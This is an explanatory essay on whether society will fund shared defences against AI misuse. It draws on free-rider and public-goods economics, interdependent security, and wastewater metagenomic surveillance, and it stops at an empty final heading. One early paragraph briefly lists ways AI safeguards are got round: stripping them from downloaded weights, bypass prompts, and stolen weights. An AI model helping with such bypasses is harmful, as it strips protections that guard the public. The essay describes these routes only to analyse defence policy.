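# Underfunding of shared defences in optimistic scenarios of widespread access to AI

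## The scenario and the defences it depends on

In a defensive-diffusion scenario, capable AI becomes widely available and misuse stays contained because defences spread as well. People who find this plausible accept that a model able to find software flaws will help intruders as well as owners, and that a model capable in biology will help a few people who should not have access to it. They expect society to adapt, much as it did to cars and the internet. The adaptations include sensors that catch outbreaks early, indoor air that carries fewer germs, software with fewer holes, and power and water systems that keep running under attack. Somebody has to buy and install these defences, often for the benefit of strangers, before dangerous uses of AI become common.

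### How capabilities spread

As AI improves, the price of training the best model in the world keeps rising, while the price of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to one estimate cited in the paper, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used.

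In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that a government can watch the most advanced systems by monitoring the few companies with enormous computing clusters. Keeping one particular ability away from everybody, such as help for a novice who wants to engineer smallpox, is harder because that ability gets cheaper to achieve every year. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to suspect anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a trace of it. She estimates that a task that once required a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, estimates in *d/acc* that the step from supercomputer to laptop takes about five years.

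Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, shorten the wait. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the time from the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or better score on a common index to the release of each open model's weights. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, was 64 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind in December. Several earlier flagships also lagged by roughly two to six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of task that models can complete and estimates a lag of about 4.4 months. However, Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A general index also averages over many skills, so an open model can match closed ones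 overall and still trail in virology.

Companies that keep their weights private can train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Bernardi and colleagues list several ways around these refusals. Some developers release models without safeguards. A small team that has a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards, users of closed models find prompts that bypass them, and thieves or insiders can take the weights. One of the Llama models leaked online a week after Meta offered it to researchers on request.

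### Two endings

In the vulnerable-world scenario, wide access lets a few people cause mass harm that society cannot block. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion, such as passing a current through metal placed between two sheets of glass. Neither secrecy nor a ban on glass would have worked for long, and some of the millions of people able to cause an explosion would have done so, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every small group, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so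 widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He defines devastation as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A biological weapon could cause devastation on that scale without being especially easy to make. If a semi-skilled team of five could produce an agent able to kill billions with a year's work, one success would be enough. His general remedy is far stronger global governance together with preventive policing, which in his most extreme illustration has everyone wear a camera and microphones around their neck. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He also says a period of vulnerability can end less drastically, once some technology makes it "reasonably affordable" to stop the damage.

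In the defensive-diffusion scenario, the same people get the same models and some of them attempt something terrible, but the attempt fails or stays small. Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. Earlier outbreaks had been detected in wastewater and had spread no further. This time laboratories have the genetic sequence within a day or so, and pocket air testers receive an update to detect it. Most people do nothing, because filters and ventilation installed before the outbreak already remove much of what they would have breathed in. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Transmission drops too low to sustain an epidemic, and within two months a disease that might have been five times worse than Covid is gone.

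### Who is supposed to deploy the defences

Buterin calls his programme d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It aims to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, preferring those that do not give a central authority more power. The deployers he has in mind are therefore numerous and mostly small, such as open-source developers, local communities and people who carry an air tester because they want one. Where self-interest is not enough, he would rely on legal liability. He suggests making owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment in the course of causing a catastrophe, which would give everyone who runs a server or a laboratory a reason to secure it. He also recognises that avoiding central points of control makes many ordinary business models harder to use, so he calls strong decentralised funding of public goods "essential" to the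 vision. Public goods benefit people whether or not they paid, and one person's use does not reduce what is available to others.

Bernardi and colleagues put more emphasis on institutions. They describe a causal chain in which a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider consequences. Efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI mostly address the first two steps. What they call societal adaptation addresses the other three and takes the spread of AI as given. Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to attack a power grid. Avoidance measures, such as better detection of intruders and international agreements to prosecute them, make the attempt less attractive. Defensive measures, such as tools that find and patch flaws, make it fail. Remedial measures, such as backup power in hospitals and rehearsed plans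 for restarting the grid, limit the damage if it succeeds. Governments, companies and non-profit organisations would need to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses and put them into effect, and Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this resilience. They expect some adaptation to happen by itself, but not enough, and they ask governments, philanthropists and private bodies to fund the rest.

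*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi's companion essay, cites road safety as an encouraging precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. But cars had been common for decades by then, and much of the adjustment came in response to deaths that had already happened. With an engineered pathogen, there might not be as much time to adapt.

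Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in leading AI models and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During that time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. She would lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and accepting limited delays before open release. Those who would deploy defences include state and local governments, start-ups, established companies and private individuals. She doesn't promise that they will have enough time, since several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking.

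The length of the buffer depends largely on what marks its end. If it ends when the weights of a comparable model can be downloaded, Raschka's figures suggest it lasts two to six months from the closed model's public release. If it ends when the capability runs on a laptop, estimates from Toner and Buterin suggest roughly two to five years. An organisation can patch a great many servers in the shorter period but would struggle to refit the ventilation of a city's schools.

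The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, ask the most of government. They are responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks the risks of AI justify extraordinary measures such as restrictions on what companies may release. They think such restrictions depend on a single chokepoint and gain a few months at most, whereas resilience distributes defences across society. Their main evidence comes from software. For years, free tools have found vulnerabilities at a scale no human can match, and defenders turned those tools to their advantage because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early internet was rough, with 15-year-olds able to take down major shopping sites, and they expect schools, hospitals,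 power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk now. To protect them, the government would have to pass laws, allocate money, coordinate its agencies, build early-warning systems and keep everyone downstream informed. They doubt that the US federal government is good at any of this, after decades of accumulating veto points and procedure. Restrictions on AI companies are tempting partly because the executive branch can impose them alone.

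Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took the position further in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation, STABL. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected of the defences against AI risk and say that institutions need serious reform. They also hold that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. This puts defenders at a disadvantage, although people usually find it reassuring. A hospital that has to replace its old computers can't avoid the slow process of organisational adoption, but an attacker can, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out.

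### Four defences and an argument

Four defences recur across these writings, though none relies on all four equally. Early detection aims to find a new pathogen before it has spread far, ideally through metagenomic surveillance. This is the routine sequencing of all genetic material in samples such as wastewater, and it can reveal pathogens nobody was looking for. Clean indoor air comes from ventilation, filters and far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light of around 222 nanometres that inactivates airborne pathogens in occupied rooms. Software repair means finding flaws before attackers exploit them and installing the fixes on the machines people use. Hardened infrastructure consists of water, power and hospital systems that are hard to break into and that keep working, or recover quickly, after a break-in.

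All of these defences depend heavily on coverage, the share of relevant buildings, systems or people they protect. An excellent filter in one office will not stop an epidemic. The defences are also relatively uncontroversial. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an essay critical of the label "defensive technology", warns that tools for protecting the status quo can also protect a dictatorship, but it counts protection against pandemics and failing machines among the clearest goods.

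The argument that the scenario will fail for lack of money has four premises:

1. The scenario needs certain defences in place before dangerous capabilities are common.
2. Much of the benefit of those defences goes to people who do not pay for them.
3. Markets undersupply such goods unless an institution steps in.
4. Existing institutions will not close the gap in time.

Therefore the scenario fails at funding and deployment.

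Whether Premise 1 holds depends on when a capability becomes common, how long a defence takes to install, and how much protection a partial rollout gives. Bostrom would like protective technologies to arrive before destructive ones, but he allows that a short gap may be survivable with other countermeasures, or with luck. Biology may offer more time than software because, as Kapoor and Narayanan stress, an attacker with a capable model still needs materials, specialised equipment and skill gained through practice.

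Whether premise 2 holds depends on who gains from each purchase, which will differ from one defence to the next. An externality, or spillover, is a benefit or harm that falls on someone other than the person who decides. An employer who cleans the office air may keep part of the benefit, because staff lose fewer days to illness. A city that sequences its sewage gives a warning to every other city, most of which will not have helped pay for it. The relevant evidence is how much a defence is worth to its buyer compared with how much it is worth to everyone.

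Economic theory supports premise 3 through free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. The theory predicts that supply will stop below the level at which one more unit would cost as much as it is worth to everyone combined. It does not predict how far below, so the record of comparable goods matters more. Part of that record counts against the premise. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that the cyberdefence community itself largely paid for vulnerability-finding tools that anyone could use for free.

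Budgets, laws and rates of installation are evidence for or against premise 4, the premise that a single large decision could overturn. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". That much money could make a large difference if it reached these four defences soon, but a commitment to resilience in general does not show that it will. In support of the premise, Kapoor and Narayanan found no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of their debate support, such as audits and transparency rules.

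The scenario could also fail for reasons that have little to do with money. A defence may not work well enough at any price, a possibility Bostrom raises for nuclear weapons. The buffer may close before even a very well-funded programme could finish, as Toner worries. Or agencies may have the funds but fail to turn them into working equipment, as Kapoor and Narayanan's account of American government would suggest. One can distinguish these cases from underfunding by asking whether a much larger budget, available when the buffer opened, would have substantially raised a defence's coverage by the time the buffer closed.

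## Why shared defences attract too little money

Economists studied free riding long before concerns about AI arose, using lighthouses, armies and the draining of meadows as examples. They found that markets don't always neglect public goods. Under some conditions one buyer pays for everybody, and some kinds of protection attract too much money.

### Which of the defences are public goods

A private good such as rice is rival, since one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable, since the seller can refuse people who have not paid. A public good such as national defence is neither. A film in a cinema is excludable but not rival until the seats run out, and economists call that a club good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* stresses that a good's category can change with technology and law. Analogue radio was a public good because nobody could easily stop a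 listener from tuning in, but digital technology has changed that.

A published pathogen alert is close to a pure public good. One hospital can read it without using it up, and nobody can keep it from people who didn't pay. A company could raise revenue by selling alerts only to subscribers, but non-subscribers would still catch the disease and pass it to subscribers.

An office air filter is a club good because everyone in the room breathes the same filtered air and the landlord can keep others out. It also has a spillover, since a worker who avoids flu at the office doesn't take it home. A mask is a private good, with one buyer and one wearer, but it also has a spillover if it traps some of what the wearer breathes out.

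A software patch involves two goods, the code of the fix and its installation. Anyone can copy the code at almost no cost, so it is non-rival, and a vendor who publishes it makes it a public good. Installing the fix takes staff time and sometimes requires shutting a machine down. Installation mainly protects that machine, though it also helps protect others that an intruder could have reached through it. A donor can pay for the code and still see little benefit if nobody installs it.

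### How the shortfall arises

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard test of how much of a public good a society should buy. It should keep buying until the marginal benefits of everyone, added together, equal the marginal cost. The marginal benefit is what one more unit is worth to a person, and the marginal cost is what that unit costs to supply. For *n* people the condition is

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC.

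Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, provided that the taxes that pay for the good do not distort the economy. The rule also covers private goods. As James Buchanan points out in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, other people put no value on your bread, so the sum of everyone's valuations equals your own. Other people do value a public good, but a private buyer stops buying when their own marginal benefit equals the cost, ignoring the benefit to everyone else.

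Suppose each of 100 owners can install a defence that costs 10 and gives every owner, including the installer, a benefit of 0.5. One installation is worth 50 to the group but only 0.5 to the owner who pays for it. That owner loses 9.5 whatever the others do, so nobody installs. If everyone installed, each owner would pay 10 and receive 50, a net gain of 40. Promising to install would not be enough to achieve this, because an owner who broke the promise while the other 99 kept theirs would pay nothing and gain 49.5.

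A defence with a large spillover will go unfunded only if the buyer's own benefit also falls short of the price, or at least of the price of the better version that would protect everyone else. Suppose each installation in the example gave its owner 12 and, as before, every other owner 0.5. All 100 owners would install without any encouragement, even though the spillover would be as large as before. If the price then rose to 15, all of them would refuse, even though each installation would still be worth more than 60 to the group.

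Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argued that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless the group is quite small or uses coercion or some other special device. This claim, quoted here from Ostrom, a political scientist who spent much of her career testing it, became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

Group size matters because a member of a large group gets most of the benefit from what others contribute, and one member's decision hardly affects what the others do. David Hume made this point in the eighteenth century, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand neighbours can hardly agree on a plan, and each looks for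 an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Olson added that, in a democracy, tightly organised minorities tend to prevail over larger and looser majorities. The people who would have caught a disease that somebody stopped in time are among the loosest groups of all.

People are less selfish than the theory supposes. In a typical experiment, ten students each receive €10 and secretly decide how much of it to put in a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and shares it equally. If everyone gives everything, each leaves with €20, but a student who gives nothing while the others give everything leaves with €28. Purely self-interested players would all give nothing. According to the survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups typically contribute 40 to 60 per cent of the total that would be best for the group. Contributions decline as the game goes on, partly because many players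 give only as long as others do, and they rise when players can talk face to face. A classroom game with €10 at stake is weak evidence about a city's budget. Still, the decline is a bad sign for defences that need money every year, such as wastewater sequencing, and strangers who own buildings in different towns don't talk face to face.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

In the example of the 100 owners, every installation adds the same amount. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that this is only one of several possibilities. The benefit everyone gets may be the sum of the contributions, but it may also be set by the smallest contribution (a weakest-link good) or the largest (a best-shot good).

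The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies the three cases to computer systems and explains them with city walls. In one, the strength of a single wall depends on the total work of its builders. In another, the wall varies in height and attackers come over the lowest stretch, so only that stretch counts. In the third, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

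In his basic model, two parties each choose how much effort to make. Each weighs the cost of its own effort against the value it would get from a working system, and ignores the value to the other. When reliability depends on the sum of their efforts, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. Total effort is too low, and sometimes the wrong party makes it, because the one who cares most may not be the one who could do the work at the lowest cost. The same happens in the best-shot case. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the least motivated party, so reliability settles at the level that party would choose, or lower if each expects the other to do little.

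The effect of adding people depends on how their efforts combine. When efforts add up and everyone is identical, total effort stays the same as more people join, but the ideal amount grows. For a weakest-link good, identical parties who manage to coordinate provide the ideal amount, because each must build their own stretch of wall to get any protection and finds it worth building. Real operators differ, however, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one faces very high costs. Varian concludes that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow.

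A defence that needs every operator to act can easily fail, even when each operator is reliable. If ten operators must all act and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all ten act is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, each operator would have to be about 99 per cent reliable. If one success out of ten is enough, the chance of success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, even if each attempt has only a 10 per cent chance. Both results assume that the operators succeed or fail independently. If they all used one contractor and succeeded or failed together, the chances would be 90 per cent when everyone must act and 10 per cent when one success is enough.

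The figure of 65 per cent also holds only if people try as hard when others are trying too. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding backups can make a system less reliable, because each person counts on the rest. If each of the ten relaxed so much that their chance of success fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the group would succeed slightly less often than one person working alone at 10 per cent.

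Experiments support the idea that free riding depends on how contributions combine. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute under each of the three rules and found the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods. This fits the theory, because someone who holds back from a weakest-link good directly lowers their own protection. When such a good fails, it makes sense to look first for an operator who couldn't afford to do more, or who expected the others to do too little.

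### Where each defence falls

Few real defences match one of these cases exactly. Cornes and Hartley (2007) study the goods in between, which they call "weaker-link" and "better-shot". With a weaker-link good, low contributions affect the overall level of protection more than high ones do, but the lowest contribution does not determine it alone.

Early detection is a better-shot good. Once one laboratory has identified a new pathogen and published the result, everyone can use it, and a second discovery a week later does little more than confirm it. But nobody knows where an outbreak will begin, so the chance of an early discovery grows with the number of places being monitored. A single funder can pay for the whole network, including any sampling needed abroad. It makes sense for the funder to be whoever has most to lose, probably the government of a large country or a few rich countries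 together, and not to wait for others to contribute. Asking every town for a voluntary share would invite free riding, which Harrison and Hirshleifer found was worst with best-shot goods.

The benefits of clean indoor air add up more like a sum. Each room with cleaner air removes some opportunities for infection, even if the air in another room stays bad, though a crowded classroom matters more than a storeroom. Owners and occupants can reasonably pay for what they gain themselves. Public money should then go where it prevents the most further infections per dollar, which may not be in the rooms whose owners ask for it.

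In software repair, finding a flaw and writing the fix is a best-shot task, because one good fix serves every copy of the program. A large technology company or a government can sensibly pay for it on behalf of everyone. Installing the fix is closer to a weakest-link task wherever one compromised machine gives an intruder access to the others. Between unrelated organisations it is more like a sum, since a clinic that has patched its computers isn't much less safe because a bakery in another city hasn't. Money for installation should go to the organisations least able to do it themselves, since it would achieve almost nothing at a bank that already patches within a day.

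In a connected system such as a power grid, hardened infrastructure is a weakest-link good because every operator depends on the least protected one. The weakest operator needs the money most, and stronger operators have a selfish reason to help pay. Many water systems serve separate towns, so if one fails, its own customers suffer, and they can't install better controls themselves. These utilities underinvest more because a failure might cost them only a few days' revenue while a whole town goes without water than because they free ride on each other. Other utilities have no selfish reason to help, so the money has to come from customers or taxpayers. Backup generators and spare hospital beds don't follow the weakest-link pattern, because each one adds protection by keeping some service going when another part fails.

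How contributions combine also affects which legal rules would work. For weakest-link goods, Varian finds that making a party pay whenever the system fails does not in general produce the right effort. Courts have to set a standard of due care and make only those who fall below it pay. Vitalik Buterin's proposal to hold owners liable for equipment that an AI hijacks would probably need such a standard.

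### When neglect spreads

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) describes owners who hold back on security because others are not providing it, unlike free riders, who hold back because others already are. The paper's main example is an airline deciding whether to screen luggage. Screening protects the airline against bombs in bags it checks in itself, but not in bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta and transferred through Frankfurt to the flight in London. Nobody inspected it at either airport.

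Kunreuther and Heal illustrate the problem with two identical airlines and deliberately large risks. An explosion costs an airline 1,000. Without screening, it has a 20 per cent chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane. If the other airline doesn't screen, a transferred bag adds a 10 per cent chance of an explosion. Screening costs 185. The expected costs to airline A are:

| | Airline B screens | Airline B does not screen |
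|---|---:|---:|
| **Airline A screens** | 185 | 285 |
| **Airline A does not screen** | 200 | 280 |

If B screens, A should spend 185 to avoid an expected loss of 200. If B does not, screening is worth only 180 to A, because one time in ten a bag from B would have destroyed the plane anyway. Each therefore does best to copy the other. Both may end up screening, or neither may, although both would much rather pay 185 than face an expected loss of 280. If neither screens, it is not because either is trying to get protection for nothing.

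The problem hardly changes with more airlines. When ten airlines all fail to screen, screening is still worth about 181 to any one of them, because a bomb can explode only once. But a computer virus can infect every machine on a network, so the value of protecting one machine falls towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. With the same numbers in Kunreuther and Heal's formula for computers, protecting one machine is worth 180 if it has one unprotected neighbour, about 77 if it has nine, and about 1 if it has 49. A manager who keeps an office's computers secure may therefore be right to think that an upgrade would waste money if the rest of the network is poorly protected.

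This kind of failure can be cheap to fix. If one of the two airlines is sure that the other will screen bags, it will want to screen them too. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, work out the smallest coalition whose investment would lead everyone else to invest, and show that this is also the cheapest way to get everyone to invest. An industry association could bring this about by refusing to accept bags from airlines that don't screen. A funder could also do it by paying for screening at only some of the airlines, and might be able to stop paying once the rest had joined.

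With vaccination, by contrast, the more people around you are vaccinated, the less likely you are to catch the disease and the less you gain from being vaccinated yourself. Clean air is probably closer to vaccination than to airline security. If schools and offices across a city have good filters, less disease circulates, and the next buyer gains less from a filter. Short-term funding might therefore be enough to secure a computer network, while indoor air would need support for longer, because people have less reason to buy filters as more buildings install them.

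### Buyers who pay for everyone

Shared defences can be fully funded even when most of the benefit goes to other people. If one company owns 30 of the 100 buildings in the earlier example, each installation, wherever it is, gives the company 15 and costs 10. The company would therefore gain by paying to equip all 100 buildings, including the 70 it doesn't own. The other owners would each get a benefit of 50 for nothing. Any company that owns more than 20 of the buildings would also gain by paying for them all.

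This may help explain the free vulnerability-finding tools that Kapoor and Narayanan use as evidence against the gloomy view. A company with a vast number of servers can gain enough from safer software to pay for the tools, even if its competitors use them too. The explanation works best for finding flaws, where one large buyer can supply everybody. There is less hope for installing the fixes, because the company cannot easily patch a machine that belongs to a rural hospital.

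Small groups can also manage without a dominant member. Ostrom studied people who share natural resources, such as fisheries, and found that under certain conditions, including access to reliable information, they can organise themselves to protect the resource without state regulation or private ownership. A handful of grid operators who deal with each other every week might do something similar. The owners of all the office buildings in a country would probably find it much harder because, like Hume's thousand neighbours, they are too numerous to coordinate easily.

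A supplier can also tie a public good to something it can charge for. Dues on ships that used British ports, calculated by tonnage, financed many of the country's lighthouses, although John Stuart Mill thought that nobody would build a lighthouse out of self-interest because passing ships could not be made to pay. A landlord who charges more rent for an office with clean air, or a software company that includes security updates in a subscription, collects money in much the same way. But a laboratory that publishes outbreak warnings has no obvious paid product or service to tie them to.

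Some people also give because they care about others or think it wrong not to contribute. Studies of public radio cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey found that each extra dollar of government money reduced private donations by only 12 to 19 cents. Donors to pandemic preparedness may not respond the same way, but if they do, most public spending on shared defences would add to total funding rather than replace private donations.

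### Protection that moves the attack elsewhere

Spillovers from protection can also be harmful. A burglar who sees a strong lock may try the house next door, which shifts the loss to a neighbour. Suppose a lock costs 10 and saves its owner 30 in expected losses. If every burglary it prevents happens next door instead, society has spent 10 and gained nothing. Owners would still gain 20 from each lock, so they would buy too many.

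Whether a car tracker protects other owners depends largely on whether thieves can see it. Lojack is a small radio transmitter that an owner hides in a car and the police activate after a theft. Because it is invisible from the outside, it does not make that particular car less likely to be stolen. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that auto theft fell sharply in American cities after Lojack arrived. Thieves could no longer tell which cars were safe to steal, so owners without a tracker benefited too. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that in central cities every three trackers prevented one theft a year. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas an additional tracker brought society benefits worth up to 15 times its cost,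 but that its buyer received less than a tenth of them. Some insurers offered discounts, but these were far too small to make up the difference.

In Mexico, thieves knew which cars had trackers because Ford installed Lojack in certain models in four states and its distributors advertised it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records to compare thefts before and after. The risk of theft for protected cars fell by 48 per cent, or about 119 thefts a year, while thefts of the same models in states without the programme rose by about 22 a year. So about a fifth of the reduction was offset by thefts from other owners. He found no clear shift to other models. *Alarming Behavior*, a study of burglar alarms, also finds that some burglaries are diverted to homes without alarms, but concludes that the overall social effect is probably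 positive.

People can therefore buy too much visible protection, but only if it moves a large part of the harm elsewhere instead of preventing it. The lock that costs 10 and saves its owner 30 would cost society more than it saves only if more than two-thirds of the burglaries it stops at the owner's home happened elsewhere. The share of thefts displaced in Mexico was far lower, but thieves who want parts for one model of car have fewer alternative targets than criminals who attack computers for ransom.

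Displacement, where one party's defences shift attacks onto others, hardly matters for defences against disease. An airborne virus cannot seek out the building with the worst ventilation, and early detection in one city does not make another city sicker. Displacement matters much more for computer networks, power and water. A gang that wants money can move from a well-defended hospital to a poorly defended one, and a group that wants to cut off a town's water, but does not care which town, can look for the easiest target. If only rich operators buy visible defences, some of their spending will shift attacks onto poorer operators. Part of the spending on defending infrastructure could then be excessive while the weakest operators still had far too little.

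### Attackers who respond and regulators who lack information

Attackers also choose how much effort to make. When Varian adds an attacker to his model, the outcome depends on each side's ratio of the cost of effort to the benefit it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter him. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. A tool that makes attacks much cheaper without helping defenders could therefore shift the outcome from deterrence to an expensive contest.

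*Geopolitical Risk, Firm Resilience, and Regulation* (Auray and Loss, September 2026) presents a theoretical model in which companies can invest in resilience, which includes cyber defences, spare inventory, alternative suppliers and general preparedness. Some companies can do this more cheaply than others. An attacker decides whether and how heavily to strike, and the expected damage depends on the companies' combined resilience. Each company's investment therefore helps to deter attacks on the rest. A regulator can subsidise resilience, but raising public money has a cost of its own, and the regulator does not know what protection costs each company.

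A simplified example shows why ignorance of costs leads to less protection. Suppose that protecting each of two companies is worth 12 to society, that one can do it for 5 and the other for 9, and that neither will act unless a subsidy covers its full cost. Every 1 of public money also costs society an extra 0.3 because of the taxes needed to raise it. A regulator who knew both costs would pay 5 to one company and 9 to the other. Protecting the expensive company would then cost society 11.7, which is less than the benefit of 12. A regulator who cannot tell the companies apart has to offer 9 to both, which gives the cheap company 4 more than it needs. Raising taxes for that overpayment costs society another 1.2, so protecting the expensive company now costs 12.9, more than it is worth. The regulator therefore offers only 5, and the expensive company stays unprotected.

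Auray and Loss call the higher figure a virtual cost. In their model, it exceeds the physical cost of resilience for all but the most efficient companies. As a result, even the best subsidy scheme leaves resilience lower, and attacks more likely or more intense, than if the regulator had full information.

A dynamic version of the model treats resilience as a stock that wears out and needs renewal. In the simplest case, the attacker considers only the present. In the other three, defences become less effective over time, attack technology improves faster when resilience is low, or the attacker plans ahead and wears resilience down. Companies underinvest in all four cases. The case with improving attack technology is the most worrying for a defensive-diffusion scenario, because weak defences today make it more rewarding to develop better attacks, which make tomorrow's defences less adequate.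 Delay would therefore cause harm beyond the damage done in the meantime.

The model supports premise 3 but also complicates it. Government intervention helps, but even a well-meaning, competent regulator achieves less than it could with full information. Much of this follows from the model's assumptions. In the example with two companies, the shortfall would disappear if public money cost nothing extra to raise, or if an inspector could find out what each company's protection cost. Auray and Loss do not estimate the size of the shortfall in any real industry, so their results don't show whether it would leave a country slightly exposed or nearly defenceless.

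Some evidence comes from their companion study, with Al-Gamrh, of a large set of listed companies in the European Union and the United States. The average company became more resilient as geopolitical risk rose, while companies in critical sectors responded more weakly and often became less resilient. This pattern is worrying, but the study measured resilience through capital spending, inventories and foreign assets, so a company could score well and still leave its control systems open to anyone on the internet.

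## Detecting an unknown pathogen early

Doctors often discover a new disease when several patients fall ill and no standard test explains why. A virus that spreads for weeks before causing symptoms could infect much of the population by then. Metagenomic surveillance looks for the virus's genetic material instead, without anyone needing to know in advance which virus to look for. Laboratories already do this on a small scale. A national system would cost a large government little, but most public money for monitoring has gone to tests for known diseases.

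### From sample to alarm

Most wastewater monitoring relies on PCR, a method that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* likens PCR to searching a document for one word, and metagenomic sequencing to reading the document. PCR is fast and fairly cheap, but it detects only the sequences someone has chosen to look for. During outbreaks of Marburg, Ebola and mpox in Africa, CBS News reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could test aircraft wastewater only for mpox.

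SecureBio, a non-profit in Boston, sequences sewage with a group of university laboratories in a network called CASPER. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes the process. Partners collect sewage every week, in some places from systems that serve more than a million people. A laboratory extracts the genetic material, using methods that favour viruses, and a machine reads about a billion fragments from each sample. Most of these "reads" come from bacteria, human cells and other sources of no interest.

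Software then compares the reads with databases of known organisms and raises an alert if it finds a dangerous one. To find engineered viruses, it looks for reads that join sequences not normally found together. Another program searches for overlapping reads on either side of the join to reveal more of the organism it came from. The network once found an engineered cytomegalovirus this way. It was harmless and came from vaccine research at one of the sites.

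A new natural virus might show no sign of engineering and match nothing in a database. In *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health*, the Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium proposed looking instead for any sequence that makes up an exponentially rising share of samples week after week. Such a rise means something is spreading, even if it hasn't been identified. The disadvantage is that it takes several samples to detect the growth.

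People still have to decide whether a flagged sequence matters. SecureBio now uses AI models to handle the clear-cut cases, which cuts the work for human reviewers by about 80 per cent, according to its March update (SecureBio, 2026). *High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China* recommends following up any unexpected result with a repeat sample and a second method, such as a PCR test for the suspicious sequence. A laboratory would normally want these checks done before a health department acts on the result. As of March, CASPER's fastest result took seven days, from a sewage sample containing measles to a call to local officials.

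A nasal swab contains far less unrelated material than sewage, but it represents only one person, so SecureBio pools swabs from volunteers. It had collected more than 16,000 in Boston by March. Hospitals can also sequence samples from patients with severe illness, which gives doctors a diagnosis as well as warning the country, but this testing will miss a virus that has not yet made anyone seriously ill.

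### How many people would be infected first

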